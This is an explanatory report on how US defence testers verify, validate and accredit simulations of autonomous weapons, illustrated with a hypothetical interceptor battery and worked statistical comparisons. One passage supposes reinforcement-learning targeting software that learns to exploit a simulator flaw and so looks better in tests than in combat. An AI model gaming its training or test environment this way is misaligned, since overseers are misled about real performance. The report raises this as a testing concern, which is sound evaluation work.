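# Accrediting simulation to stand in for scarce live trials of autonomous weapons

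## Why weapon testers turn to simulation

An autonomous weapon chooses and attacks its own targets after a person switches it on. Before a defence ministry fields such a weapon, it needs evidence that the weapon works and seldom makes a serious error, such as firing at a friendly aircraft. The most direct evidence comes from live trials, in which the real weapon operates in the physical world, with or without a live warhead. Testers can rarely stage more than a few dozen realistic trials, which is too few to show that an error is rare. After thirty trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence.

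Ministries use simulation to make up for part of the shortage of live trials. In a simulated engagement, the weapon or a model of it faces a modelled target in modelled surroundings, and a computer can repeat the engagement thousands of times. The results deserve more weight the more closely the simulation matches reality, so ministries have formal procedures for checking simulations and approving them for particular uses. Many of the public documents on those procedures come from the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025. Its developmental testing office sponsored a first workshop on the special problems of autonomy in 2015, according to the department's *Autonomous Systems* web page.

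### Autonomous weapons and a running example

Under the official US definition, a weapon is autonomous if, after somebody has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator." The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes this definition and defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has picked. The longer definition in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) states that autonomous weapons include operator-supervised ones, which a person can override without having to approve each shot.

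What counts as an autonomous weapon depends on policy as well as engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, though operators have used them with a person making the final decision to attack. The official definition may also change. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive containing it.

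An interceptor battery guarding an air base is a useful example. Its radar detects objects in the air. Its software classifies them as hostile or harmless, decides which to engage and launches a missile, and the missile's own seeker guides it over the last stretch. An operator watches a screen and can veto a launch, but may have only seconds to do so in a fast raid. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) exempts supervised weapons that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks from the senior-level review that most other autonomous weapons need. The department still requires realistic trials of these exempt weapons and wants confidence that they will work against opponents who adapt to them.

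Suppose the ministry has defined a failure as the battery launching at a friendly aircraft. The failure rate is then the probability that an engagement drawn from stated conditions of use ends in such a launch.

### Developmental, operational and live-fire testing

Developmental testing shows engineers whether a design meets its requirements and where it fails. It begins while they are still writing those requirements, and much of it involves single components or early prototypes. In a developmental trial of the interceptor, testers might fire one missile at one drone flying a known path to see whether the seeker locks on at the intended distance.

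Operational testing concerns the military unit that will use the weapon. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the instruction that governs these trials, calls for production-standard equipment, ordinary trained users and realistic combat conditions. The manufacturer's staff may take part only in the roles they would have in real operations. Each military service has an independent operational test agency that runs the tests and reports to the head of the service. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office, monitors the programmes it has selected for oversight. In an operational trial of the interceptor, the soldiers who will crew the battery would defend the base against a mixed raid. A claim about the failure rate in service depends mainly on such trials, because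 they come closest to actual use.

In live-fire testing, testers attack a system to learn whether it and its crew survive, or fire a weapon at a realistic target to learn whether it destroys the target. For the interceptor, that could mean setting off its warhead beside a real cruise missile body. "Live trial" is a broader term that also covers developmental and operational trials with a dummy warhead. US law requires live-fire tests on a complete, combat-loaded system, but the secretary of defense can waive this requirement where such testing would be unreasonably expensive and impractical. The Department of Defense then requires a substitute plan that combines component tests, accredited simulation and, where appropriate, combat data.

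### Why realistic live trials are scarce

The most obvious reason to use simulation is the cost of live trials. An intercept test uses up a missile and often the target, and each trial also ties up a range, instruments, data collectors and the troops who play both sides.

Safety constrains live trials of autonomous weapons more than trials of other weapons, because a weapon that picks its own targets might pick the wrong one. Range officers therefore clear aircraft and ships from a wide area and restrict the directions of fire. These precautions can remove the conditions a trial needs to reveal a failure. The interceptor battery, for example, can launch at a friendly aircraft by mistake only if one is in the sky, and the safety rules keep crewed aircraft well away. Regulations also limit the airspace and radio spectrum open to military use, which makes heavy jamming difficult to stage.

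Secrecy further limits what militaries can test in live trials. A foreign ship or satellite in the right place can record a radar's signals during a trial, so militaries have reason to keep some wartime settings switched off in the open air. Live trials can also involve a good deal of imitation, because testers seldom own the enemy's current missiles and drones. Instead, they fly surrogates, which are substitute targets that imitate the real thing's speed, size or radar reflection. The Department of Defense wants programme managers to have these surrogates accredited early.

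Software changes can make the results of the few live trials out of date. Suppose engineers correct the interceptor's classification software after the twelfth trial. The first twelve results now come from an earlier version of the weapon, and somebody has to judge whether they still count. The 2024 instruction provides for a review of earlier data that later hardware or software changes may have affected. Thirty trials spread over five software versions may provide much less evidence about the fielded version than thirty trials of that version would.

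Autonomy also increases the number of trials testers want. The human operator of a conventional weapon notices an unusual situation and adjusts. An autonomous weapon has to handle every combination of weather, terrain, bystanders, friendly forces and enemy tactics by itself, and the Department of Defense puts the number of possible combinations in the billions to trillions. Engineers can often calculate how a missile will fly at an altitude between two they have tested, but they have no comparable physics for a classifier that learned from examples, so its behaviour between two tested cases may surprise them.

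### Kinds of simulation

The kinds of simulation differ in which parts of the engagement are real. In a constructive simulation, software represents every part, including the radar, the missile, the raid, the weather and the operator at the screen. Such a simulation can often run faster than real time and get through thousands of raids overnight, though the Department of Defense cautions that some autonomy software behaves realistically only at its normal speed. The department also advises testers to put the weapon's actual software inside the simulation when practical. This matters for the interceptor because, if programmers substitute a simplified classifier, testers will be counting the substitute's mistaken launches instead of the weapon's. The manufacturer may own the real code, so getting it can require a contract negotiation.

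A virtual simulation puts real people at the controls of simulated equipment. Soldiers sit at a copy of the battery's console and decide whether to veto launches against a simulated raid. This is how testers learn whether a crew can use the veto effectively when twenty tracks appear at once, but the simulation has to run in real time and the crew gets tired. Testers also call this human-in-the-loop simulation, but in policy debates "human in the loop" describes a weapon that needs a person's approval to fire.

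Hardware-in-the-loop simulation connects real parts of the weapon to a modelled world. Engineers might mount the missile's seeker in a laboratory chamber, feed it artificial radar echoes or heat images, and let its guidance computer steer a missile that never leaves the building. The rig exposes timing faults and electronic noise that an all-software model could miss. The scene in front of the seeker is still somebody's model. (The abbreviation HITL can mean either hardware- or human-in-the-loop, so it pays to check which one a document intends.)

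Mixed live, virtual and constructive testing combines real equipment, people in simulators and computer-generated forces. An air-defence battery's real radar could track one real drone over the range while pilots in distant simulators fly two friendly jets and a computer supplies thirty more attackers. The battery's software receives all of them as tracks, and a mistaken launch decision endangers nobody. But the real radar never has to detect the simulated jets, so the test will miss any mistaken launches caused by how the radar detects friendly aircraft. Test teams usually begin with mostly constructive elements and add people and real equipment as the weapon matures.

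### Verification, validation and accreditation

Youngblood, Pace and colleagues (2000) explained three terms in *Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation*. Verification determines whether developers built the simulation correctly, validation whether they built the right simulation, and accreditation whether it suits a particular use.

Verification means checking that a simulation's code does what its designers specified. For example, the designers of the interceptor simulation might specify that its radar model should drop a track after three sweeps without an echo. If the code drops the track after two, the programmers have made a mistake, and they can find it without using a real radar.

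Validation needs the real radar, or at least data from it. The code may follow the specification perfectly, yet the real radar may hold tracks in rain for much longer than the simulated one. Analysts look for such differences by comparing simulated engagements with live trials under matching conditions. The Department of Defense defines validation as determining how accurately a model represents the real world for its intended uses, so a simulation is valid only for particular uses. A radar model that works well for training crews could be far too crude for counting mistaken launches.

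Accreditation is an official decision that a simulation is acceptable for one stated use. For the interceptor, that use might be estimating how often the battery misses slow drones over flat land in clear weather. The decision would not support a claim about fast missiles over the sea. Youngblood and colleagues call accreditation a management judgment. Verification and validation supply the evidence, but a responsible official still has to decide whether a known mismatch matters for the intended use.

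### Three jobs for simulation

Much of the disagreement about whether simulation can stand in for live trials comes from treating three different jobs as one.

The easiest use of simulation is finding faults. Engineers put the interceptor's software through strange combinations of events until it makes an error, such as classing a sharply turning transport aircraft as a missile. They then try to reproduce the error on real equipment. If the simulator caused it, they have only lost some time. A fairly crude simulator can do this well, since nobody has to conclude anything from the runs that went smoothly.

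Simulation can also show performance in conditions that testers cannot stage, such as a sixty-missile raid under heavy jamming. Here, runs without failures do count as evidence, but few live results exist for comparison. Testers can check the simulation against smaller raids and component tests, then extrapolate. A rough answer is enough for some decisions. A ministry choosing between two interceptors, for example, may not need to know whether the better one stops 80% or 85% of the raid. But the Department of Defense goes too far when it credits simulation in the guidebook with "a solution to address all operational conditions and edge cases". A simulator can produce only the conditions that somebody has thought to model, and the simulated weapon may not behave like the real one in them. The same guidebook lists scarce data and unrealistic assumptions among the method's limits.

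The remaining job, adding simulated engagements to the trials used to estimate a failure rate, places the strictest requirement on a simulation. The Department of Defense allows simulation results to take the place of operational or live-fire data, and calls them runs for record. If an analyst pools 3,000 of these runs with thirty live trials as one sample, the simulated battery has to launch at friendly aircraft as often as the real battery would in the same mix of conditions. Even a generally realistic simulation may not do this, because a rare failure may depend on one small detail. Suppose that hills near the base sometimes garble the radio signal that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves, and that nobody modelled the effect. The simulated battery could finish all 3,000 runs without a mistaken launch while the real one made such a launch once in every 200 engagements, and thirty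 live trials would probably not reveal the difference.

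## How a simulation is accredited

US officials follow a written procedure to decide whether a simulation may supply runs for record. The Department of Defense sets the general policy in Instruction 5000.61, *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024). It covers every simulation that supports the department's decisions and lets officials match the effort to the risk of relying on the results. The department's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) gives the detailed rules for simulations used in operational and live-fire tests of weapons. It applies to any simulation that produces or supports runs for record, including hardware-in-the-loop rigs, mixed live and simulated environments and models of enemy equipment.

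Suppose the interceptor's programme office wants to count simulated raids as evidence about mistaken launches. The programme manager, who runs the weapon's development, sets up a working group on simulation and finds the money and range time. A simulation manager is responsible for building, verifying and validating the tool. The operational test agency decides whether to accredit it, although for a live-fire test the organisation responsible for that test would decide instead. If the programme is under DOT&E's oversight, as we assume here, that office reviews the plans and reports.

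The interceptor team would produce these documents, roughly in this order:

| Document | Who prepares it | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Test and evaluation master plan, with the simulation strategy | The programme's test team | DOT&E approves it |
| Accreditation plan | Operational test agency | DOT&E reviews it |
| Verification and validation plan | Simulation manager, in coordination with the agency | DOT&E reviews it |
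| Verification and validation report | Simulation manager | It goes to the programme manager, the test team and DOT&E |
| Accreditation report | Operational test agency | It goes to the same recipients, before the runs for record |
| Report on the simulation results and their uncertainty | Simulation manager, in coordination with the agency | It informs the decision about the weapon |

The accreditation record must identify the accreditation authority, the decision and the exact version of the simulation. Neither the instruction nor the manual sets the rank of the person who signs for the agency.

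### Intended use and acceptability criteria

The procedure starts with a statement of intended use, which, under the Department of Defense instruction, describes the problem, how the team will apply the simulation and the kind of output it will produce. For the interceptor, the use might be to estimate the probability of a launch at a friendly aircraft during raids of up to twenty objects, over the terrain around the base, in clear weather or rain and without jamming. The team would run the battery's actual software in a constructive simulation several thousand times. A vaguer statement, such as "support the evaluation of the interceptor", would not set a standard to validate the simulation against.

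The working group puts a summary of the intended use into the test and evaluation master plan, which sets out the programme's test campaign. The group also lists improper uses, known limitations, the live data it will need and the cost. This is the time to settle the contract with the manufacturer. The Department of Defense tells test organisations to seek access to the company's simulation tools, test data and experts, because government analysts need that access to check the model.

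The operational test agency begins by writing an accreditation plan. The plan sets acceptability criteria, the standards the simulation has to meet, including how much uncertainty in the results the agency will tolerate. For example, the agency might require simulated detection ranges to fall within 5% of measured ones on average. Setting that figure early makes it harder to relax the standard later if the comparison comes out badly and the schedule is short.

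The agency's choice of which quantities to compare matters a great deal. Thirty live trials can show fairly well whether the simulation's detection ranges match those in the trials, but a simulation could meet that criterion and still give the wrong rate of mistaken launches. The manual requires criteria that suit the intended use, but the agency must work out which measurable quantities are relevant to a failure that will probably never occur in the trials.

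### The validation plan

The simulation manager's plan must follow the outline in Military Standard 3022 (MIL-STD-3022). The standard provides templates for the accreditation plan, the verification and validation plan, and the two matching reports. The four documents share much of their information, so the templates let one group reuse what another has written. The general instruction only recommends the templates, but the manual requires validation plans to follow the outline.

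For the interceptor, the plan would name the outputs to compare with live data, such as detection range, the time at which the software classifies a track and the decision to launch. It would list the conditions that testers will vary, including the number of drones and the amount of rain, and justify the number of live and simulated trials. The Department of Defense also requires the plan to describe conditions that the team will not vary and missing parameters that could significantly change the results. That description should include hills that garble identification signals, but a plan can meet every formal standard and still omit them if nobody on the team suspects the problem.

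Several organisations may help decide whether parts of the model are accurate. The Defense Intelligence Agency is the final validation authority for representations of foreign forces. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency is responsible for representations of terrain, and each military service has final authority over how its own forces are represented in models that many programmes share. Models that are accurate on their own may still not work together. For example, the interceptor's radar model might report positions once a second while the missile model needs them ten times a second. The working group therefore has to verify and validate the connections between models, even if each model is already accredited.

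DOT&E's staff see drafts of the plan. The final version must reach them at least 30 days before the test, the required accreditation or the runs for record.

### Live data and the ban on reusing it

Data for validation can come from the manufacturer's tests, developmental and operational trials, training exercises or combat. Early data may cover a single component, such as a seeker on a laboratory bench, while later data may cover the complete battery. The Department of Defense wants live and simulated conditions to match over as much of the intended range of use as possible. For example, a live trial against two drones in dry air is a poor check on a simulated raid by twenty drones in rain.

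The manual describes a repeating cycle in which the team predicts the result of a live trial, runs the trial and uses the difference to improve the simulation. It also forbids validating a simulation with data used to create, fit or train it. Suppose engineers adjust the radar model until it reproduces the first ten live trials. Its agreement with those trials then shows mainly that the adjustment worked. The engineers may have found the right physics, or they may have made one error cancel another, and only new trials can help show which.

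When trials are scarce, this rule can make it harder to detect a mismatch between the simulation and the real system. Suppose the simulated battery misreads 2% of friendly identification signals, the real one misreads 10%, and each live trial includes one such signal. An analyst who allows at most a 5% chance of a false alarm would report a mismatch after three or more misreadings in the trials. With thirty trials available for validation, the chance of detecting this fivefold discrepancy is about 59%. If the engineers have used ten of the thirty for tuning, it falls to about 32%, though all thirty still count as live trials of the weapon itself. Under the manual, teams are expected to establish how much data is enough, partly through calculations like these, called power analyses.

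A team gets more from each live trial if it records the simulation's prediction beforehand. The result then tests the version that made the prediction, and engineers can still use it to change the model. But the revised version has not been tested this way, so a team that keeps refining the simulation until the last live trial may have no unused data to validate its best model.

### Extrapolation beyond the live data

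The rules on extrapolation are less strict. The Department of Defense says that teams should collect live data in a way that minimises extrapolation, and that missing live data may sometimes prevent accreditation for the conditions concerned. It does not limit how far a simulation may go beyond the trials, so the operational test agency has to judge that case by case.

Instead of comparing the simulation directly with live trials, the team can vary the inputs to see which change the results, compare the simulation with a more detailed one, or ask specialists to review it. It can also divide the simulation into parts, validate each part with laboratory or developmental data, and check the connections between them. These methods can expose errors, but they provide weaker evidence than live trials. For example, two simulations may agree because their programmers made the same assumption.

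The manual also permits extrapolation from physical laws if the team understands the limitations and quantifies the uncertainty. This gives engineers a good case for extrapolating the missile's path, but not the decision to fire it, because no such laws govern the battery's classifier.

Even where no live comparison is possible, the validation report must quantify the uncertainty, including constant errors that more runs will not reduce. The manual accepts rough, educated guesses. A numerical guess is more useful to a decision-maker than no estimate, provided the report labels it as a guess.

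### The decision and the runs for record

The verification and validation report gives the agency the results of the comparisons, the live data behind those results, the assumptions and the limitations. It also has to explain how much the remaining uncertainty matters for the intended use. A 4% error in detection range could be harmless when estimating how many drones the battery intercepts but serious when deciding whether an operator has time to veto a launch. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) cautions against basing the accreditation decision on a statistical test alone. Specialists still have to judge whether a detectable difference has any practical effect.

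The agency may accredit the simulation only after the team has completed verification and validation for the intended evaluation and the relevant conditions. If the simulated battery agrees well with live trials in clear weather but the rain trials were cancelled, the agency could accredit the simulation for clear weather alone, and the programme would need other evidence of how the battery performs in rain.

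A readiness review comes next, and then the runs for record. For programmes under DOT&E's oversight, accreditation has to come before these runs unless DOT&E grants a waiver. The order matters because the agency would be under pressure to accredit the simulation if 3,000 simulated raids had already produced a convenient answer. A waiver removes this protection, and the Department of Defense manual specifies only which office can approve one, not what would justify it.

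DOT&E does not have to accept the results of an accredited simulation. It does its own analysis of both the validation and the runs for record, then decides how to use them in its evaluation of the weapon. So a service's test agency could accredit the interceptor simulation and DOT&E could still give it little weight. How closely DOT&E can examine a simulation depends on its staff, which shrank sharply in 2025, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

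### Using a simulation again

If another programme borrows the interceptor simulation, or the same programme uses it for a different question, the simulation needs a new accreditation. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, this applies to each new use in operational testing. The Army and the Air Force have broader accreditations for simulations that serve a class of applications, but a programme that uses such a simulation for testing must still accredit it for the specific use. An earlier accreditation can shorten the work, since the new team can concentrate on what has changed.

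Accrediting a simulation with version four of the battery's classifier only weakly supports using it with version five, even if the radar, terrain and missile models are identical. The new software may respond to details of the simulated scene that the old software ignored. For example, a flat, featureless aircraft model could be adequate for a classifier that relies on speed but useless for one that also uses shape.

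The guidebook is advice rather than policy, and its main additions are statistical methods and a suggested order of work. It adopts nine steps from a handbook by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the Pentagon:

1. Write the statement of intended use.
2. Choose the outputs to measure.
3. Identify the conditions likely to affect them.
4. Set the acceptability criteria.
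5. Estimate how much data the comparison will need.
6. Alternate between simulation and live tests until the model is good enough.
7. Verify the final version.
8. Compare that version with real-world data.
9. Decide whether it is acceptable for the intended use.

Steps six to eight comply with the ban on reusing data only if the team sets some live trials aside for the final comparison. Planning for this at step five is much easier than fixing the problem at step eight, after every trial has been used for tuning.

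The guidebook also suggests replacing the separate MIL-STD-3022 documents with shared digital records that contain equivalent information. It refers readers to NATO's *Guidelines for M&S Use Risk Identification, Analysis, and Mitigation* on how much risk a programme takes by relying on a simulation. Those guidelines cover the consequences of using a wrong result as well as the accuracy of the model. The distinction matters for the interceptor because an error of the same size is far more serious in an estimate of mistaken launches than in an estimate of missile consumption.

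### Rules for weapons that use AI

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems but creates no separate accreditation procedure for them. A simulation that complements live data on an autonomous weapon goes through the procedure described above, with extra attention to how faithfully any mixed live and simulated environment represents the weapon and its surroundings. Testers must also track the hardware and software versions in that environment.

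Most of the additional rules concern data for the AI model itself. Developers train the interceptor's classifier on one set of examples and adjust its settings with a second, which machine-learning engineers call the validation set, though it has nothing to do with validating a simulation. Testers need an independent set that shares no examples with the other two and that the developers never see. It should include unfamiliar cases, such as aircraft types absent from the training data, to test whether the classifier copes with changed conditions.

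Both the training set and the independent set may contain synthetic data, and the ban on shared examples does not stop them from sharing a simulator's faults. The same simulator could generate 100,000 images of aircraft for training and 5,000 different ones for the test. If its friendly transports always had unnaturally sharp outlines, the classifier could learn to recognise the outlines, score very well on the independent set and fail on real transports. The manual requires test plans to state which data are real and which are synthetic, so a careful reviewer could spot the risk.

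The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known correct answers. It excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced types until test procedures for them mature. Weapons that use these types must still undergo operational testing, and the simulation behind their runs for record still needs accreditation under Manual 5000.102, which has no such exclusion. However, their testers lack the AI-specific procedures, including the rules on independent test data.

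This matters for the interceptor if its designers go beyond classification. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as a technique for making a sequence of choices in a changing and perhaps hostile environment. Deciding which drone to engage first and how many missiles to keep for the next wave is such a problem. Engineers could train the software through millions of simulated raids, rewarding it for each successful defence. The software might then learn to exploit an error in the simulator, such as simulated drones never turning back after they pass the battery. Runs for record in the same simulator would reward the same behaviour, so the results would look better than the weapon's performance in combat. The accreditation manual forbids testers from validating the simulator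 with its own training data, but has no specific rule against testing a weapon in the simulator that trained it.

Generative AI raises a different difficulty because its output may have no single correct answer. If the battery's console used a language model to summarise a raid for the operator, testers would have to judge open-ended text. They could not tell from an accredited model of the radar whether a summary had led the operator to veto the wrong launch.

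The exclusions were still in place in mid-2026. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, an official list with entries up to July 10, 2026, dates both manuals December 9, 2024 and records no amendment to either. *DoW Issuances*, the department's list of instructions, shows no change to Instruction 5000.61 in entries up to late August. GAO has recommended revising test policy to require more iterative methods, including digital twins, which are simulations that exchange data with a particular real system. This could improve the flow of live data into simulations without providing methods for the excluded kinds of AI.

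The 2025 guidebook on AI does not fill the gap for developmental testers either. It introduces reinforcement learning but leaves to future releases a fuller treatment of it and the emerging problems of testing generative AI. It also defers more detailed advice on verifying, validating and accrediting data and models until the department and the services have expanded their own policies.

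## How testers judge whether a simulation is faithful

Fidelity is how closely a simulation matches the real world on chosen outputs, over a stated range of conditions. An interceptor simulation might predict detection ranges to within 3% in clear weather but be far off in rain. Another might predict detection ranges accurately in all weather but be wrong about how long the battery takes to classify a track. Calling a simulation "high-fidelity" therefore means little without specifying the outputs and conditions.

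A simulation can look real without being faithful. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on self-driving cars, separates fidelity from realism, a broader resemblance to real scenes or behaviour. A simulated drone can convince a human viewer but have the wrong temperature for a heat-seeking missile, while a radar model with no graphics may reproduce echoes very well. Extra detail does not guarantee fidelity either. A model that includes every propeller blade needs the blades' shape, material and speed, and an error in any of these could make its radar echo less accurate than that of a simpler model fitted to measurements.

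A referent is the real-world data or knowledge against which testers compare a simulation. The Department of Defense ranks referents from 1 to 9 in its simulation guidebook. Expert judgment is at the bottom, component laboratory tests are at level 3, hardware-in-the-loop data at 6, live tests of the system at 8 and data from real operations at 9. *Handbook on Statistical Design and Analysis* (Wojton, Avery and colleagues, 2019), from the Institute for Defense Analyses, supplied the guidebook's nine steps and much of its statistical advice.

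### Choosing outputs and matching the trials

The output the ministry cares about is often a poor choice for comparing a simulation with live trials. The Department of Defense advises against validating a simulation on overall results such as mission success, which a few live trials cannot estimate precisely. It prefers specific measures that strongly affect those results.

*Validating the Probability of Raid Annihilation Testbed Using a Statistical Approach* (Thomas and Dickinson, 2015) applies this approach to a US Navy simulation of ships defending themselves against cruise missiles. In its example, two missiles attack and the ship fires four interceptors. The event produces one yes-or-no result, whether the ship defeats the raid, along with two detection ranges, four miss distances and four intercept ranges.

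Testers of the interceptor battery could assess the risk of mistaken launches by recording how long the software takes to classify each friendly aircraft, how often it reads the identification signal and how close its hostility score comes to the launch threshold. Every friendly aircraft then provides data, even if the battery never launches by mistake. The method's weakness is its assumption that these quantities lead to a mistaken launch in the same way in the simulation and in reality.

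When analysts match simulated runs to live trials, they should use the conditions that actually occurred, so if the drone flew 50 metres higher than planned, the simulated drone should too. They also need runs well away from the live trials to see how the simulation behaves across the rest of its intended use. Repeating a run is pointless if the simulation always gives the same output for the same inputs, and for such simulations the guidebook recommends space-filling designs, which spread the runs across the range of inputs without leaving large gaps. Live trials vary by chance, so testers have to repeat some of them to measure that variation.

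### How many live trials the comparison needs

Power is the chance that a comparison will detect a real mismatch. It was 59% in the earlier example of misread identification signals. To calculate power for a comparison of averages, testers first choose the smallest difference that matters, δ, and estimate the natural variation between trials, σ. In a Department of Defense example about missiles, δ is a 5-metre difference in average miss distance and σ is a 10-metre standard deviation in individual misses.

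With those values and a 5% risk of a false alarm, a standard comparison of averages has roughly the following power. The calculation assumes that live and simulated misses have the same spread and that all trials are run under the same conditions.

| Live trials | Simulated runs | Chance of detecting a 5-metre mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3,000 | 17% |
| 10 | 3,000 | 35% |
| 30 | 30 | 48% |
| 30 | 3,000 | 78% |
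| 30 | 300,000 | 78% |

Extra simulated runs help at first because they give a more precise estimate of the simulation's own average. After that, the number of live trials limits the power to detect a mismatch. Thomas and Dickinson found the same plateau in the ship-defence work, where the Navy planned only one live event for each of four types of threat. With 20 simulated runs per threat, the power to detect an overall mismatch of one standard deviation was between 0.49 and 0.79, and most of the gain had come in the first ten runs. Only more live events could have raised the power much, and the test programme could not add any.

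Designs that vary several conditions at once make better use of scarce trials. In a guidebook example, about 34 trials of a helicopter's missile defences give 80% power to detect the effects of five conditions and of their pairwise combinations, assuming those effects are twice as large as the natural variation. Detecting effects half as large as the variation, as in the miss-distance case, would take about sixteen times as many trials.

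### A small example with miss distances

Suppose testers fire five interceptors and run ten simulated shots under matching conditions. A real comparison would use far more simulated shots, but small numbers make the arithmetic easy to follow.

- Live misses, in metres: 4, 7, 9, 14, 26. The average is 12.
- Simulated misses, in metres: 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 16. The average is 7.

Expert review is the oldest way to judge such data. An experienced missile engineer might look at the 26-metre miss and ask whether the seeker lost its target, a possibility no formula would suggest. But experts have no fixed standard for how far simulated results may differ from live ones. DOT&E's *Guidance on the Validation of Models and Simulation used in Operational Test* (2016) criticized the accreditation of models after somebody had looked at live and simulated results and found them "close enough". In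 the memo, since replaced by the 2024 manual, DOT&E still valued expert review but also asked for statistical tests.

A t-test compares the two averages. It divides their difference by the uncertainty in that difference:

T = (mean of simulation − mean of live) / √(s²ₘ/Nₘ + s²ᵣ/Nᵣ)

Here s² is the variance of each sample and N is its size, with the subscript m for the model and r for the referent. In the example, T is −5/4.1, or about −1.2. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the true averages were equal, is about 0.28, so the difference is not significant at the usual cut-off of 0.05. Under the 95% confidence interval, which is more informative, the real missile's average miss could be anywhere from 5.5 metres shorter than the simulated one to 15.5 metres longer.

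Two sets of misses can have the same average but be distributed differently, so testers also compare whole distributions. For every distance, they plot the share of shots that missed by that much or less. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest vertical gap between the live and simulated curves. In the example it is 0.30, because half the simulated shots but only a fifth of the live ones missed by 6 metres or less. For samples this small, the gap must reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant.

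The area metric adds up the whole gap between the two curves instead of taking its largest value. The result is a distance, here 5.0 metres. It equals the difference in averages only because the live misses are longer throughout the range. If every simulated shot missed by 10 metres, while half the live shots missed by 0 and half by 20, the averages would agree but the area would be 10 metres. The area metric has no built-in pass mark, and with few trials, chance alone produces some area. Its advantage is that analysts can include the disagreement in later predictions. The Department of Defense describes a method that widens the simulation's predictions by this amount on both sides.

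The same guidebook recommends a score called the Model Validation Level, which runs from 0 to 9 and combines fidelity with the standing of the referent and the coverage of the intended conditions. Its fidelity part runs from 0 to 1 and falls as the live and simulated averages or spreads diverge. The miss-distance data pass both significance tests but score only about 0.51 on fidelity, mainly because the live misses are twice as spread out as the simulated ones. The t-test and the KS test detect a mismatch only when the evidence for it is strong, and five live shots can hardly provide such evidence. The fidelity score measures the mismatch in the sample, whether or not chance produced it.

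### Why a passed test can mean very little

The usual statistical test starts from the assumption that the simulation and the referent agree, and rejects it only if the data are hard to reconcile with it. An inaccurate simulation is therefore more likely to pass when there are few live trials, so a programme could improve its chances of a pass by cancelling some. For example, if the average miss distance a simulation predicts is 5 metres too short, it has an 83% chance of passing a comparison with four live trials and a 22% chance with thirty.

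A perfect simulation would pass 95% of the time with either four or thirty trials. With four trials, a pass is only about 1.1 times as likely from a perfect simulation as from one that is 5 metres off, so it should barely change anyone's opinion of the simulation. With thirty trials the ratio is about 4, which makes a pass useful but still modest evidence.

The Department of Defense's guidebook gives an even starker example, in which a simulation succeeds in 8 of 22 runs and the real system in 1 of 4 trials. Fisher's exact test, which compares success rates in small samples, gives a p-value of 1, the highest possible. But with only four trials, the 95% confidence interval for the real system's success rate runs from about 1% to 81%. The guidebook concludes only that the evidence does not show the model to be invalid.

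Tests of whole distributions need still more data. The KS test and a similar test can give unreliable results with too few samples, so CNA, a US research organisation, published a simulation study in 2016 of how many they require. With thirty live trials and 3,000 simulated runs, the KS gap must reach about 0.25 to count as significant. If one real missile in ten flew wide and no simulated one did, the test would usually miss the difference.

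In an equivalence test, the analyst assumes that the simulation differs from the live trials by more than some tolerance, and accepts it only if the data rule that out. With a tolerance of 5 metres, the simulation in the miss-distance example fails, because the 90% confidence interval would have to lie entirely within 5 metres of zero and it runs from about −3 to 13. Even a perfect simulation would need about 35 live trials to have an 80% chance of passing, or about 215 if the tolerance were 2 metres. This is a fairer test for accreditation than the usual one, but programmes with a few dozen trials spread over many conditions seldom find it attractive because it requires so many.

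Comparison methods can have blind spots too. In *Evaluation Framework for Assessing Validation Methods on Modeling and Simulation Models*, Su, McCarty and colleagues (2022) examined four methods for comparing missile flights over time. They generated 270 to 300 simulated flights for each of two similar scenarios, then checked whether each method could tell which flights belonged together. They knew the right answers because all the data came from a simulation.

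The method already approved for the missile drew a band of 2.5 standard deviations around the average simulated path and passed a flight if more than 90% of its points fell inside. Its accuracy averaged 76.1% over four outputs, and none of the three alternatives did better overall. The approved method was almost perfect on height and vertical speed but often failed to separate the scenarios by ground range. Su and colleagues point out that it still told the scenarios apart consistently, because a failure on any one output rejects the flight. However, an error that affected only ground range could go undetected. A simulation with too much scatter also produces a wider band, which makes the test easier to pass.

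### Comparing over a range of conditions

If a simulation overestimates detection range by 20% in rain and underestimates it by 20% in dry air, the errors can cancel when averaged, even though the simulation is wrong in both conditions. DOT&E's *M&S for Test and Evaluation* lists averaging validation results across conditions as a common mistake and asks testers to show where a model is valid and where it is not.

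Regression does this by fitting one equation to all the live and simulated results. Thomas and Dickinson used the following form:

detection range = β₀ + β₁ (live or simulated) + β₂ (type of threat) + β₃ (live or simulated × type of threat) + error

The term β₁ measures the overall difference between live and simulated results, and β₃ measures whether that difference depends on the threat. A simulation might match live results well for three types of missile and badly for the fourth, which would show up in β₃. Each live trial contributes to the estimate of β₁, so regression can yield some information even from a test campaign with only one trial per condition. Low power is still a problem, and Thomas and Dickinson acknowledge that a non-significant β₁ supports only a weak claim.

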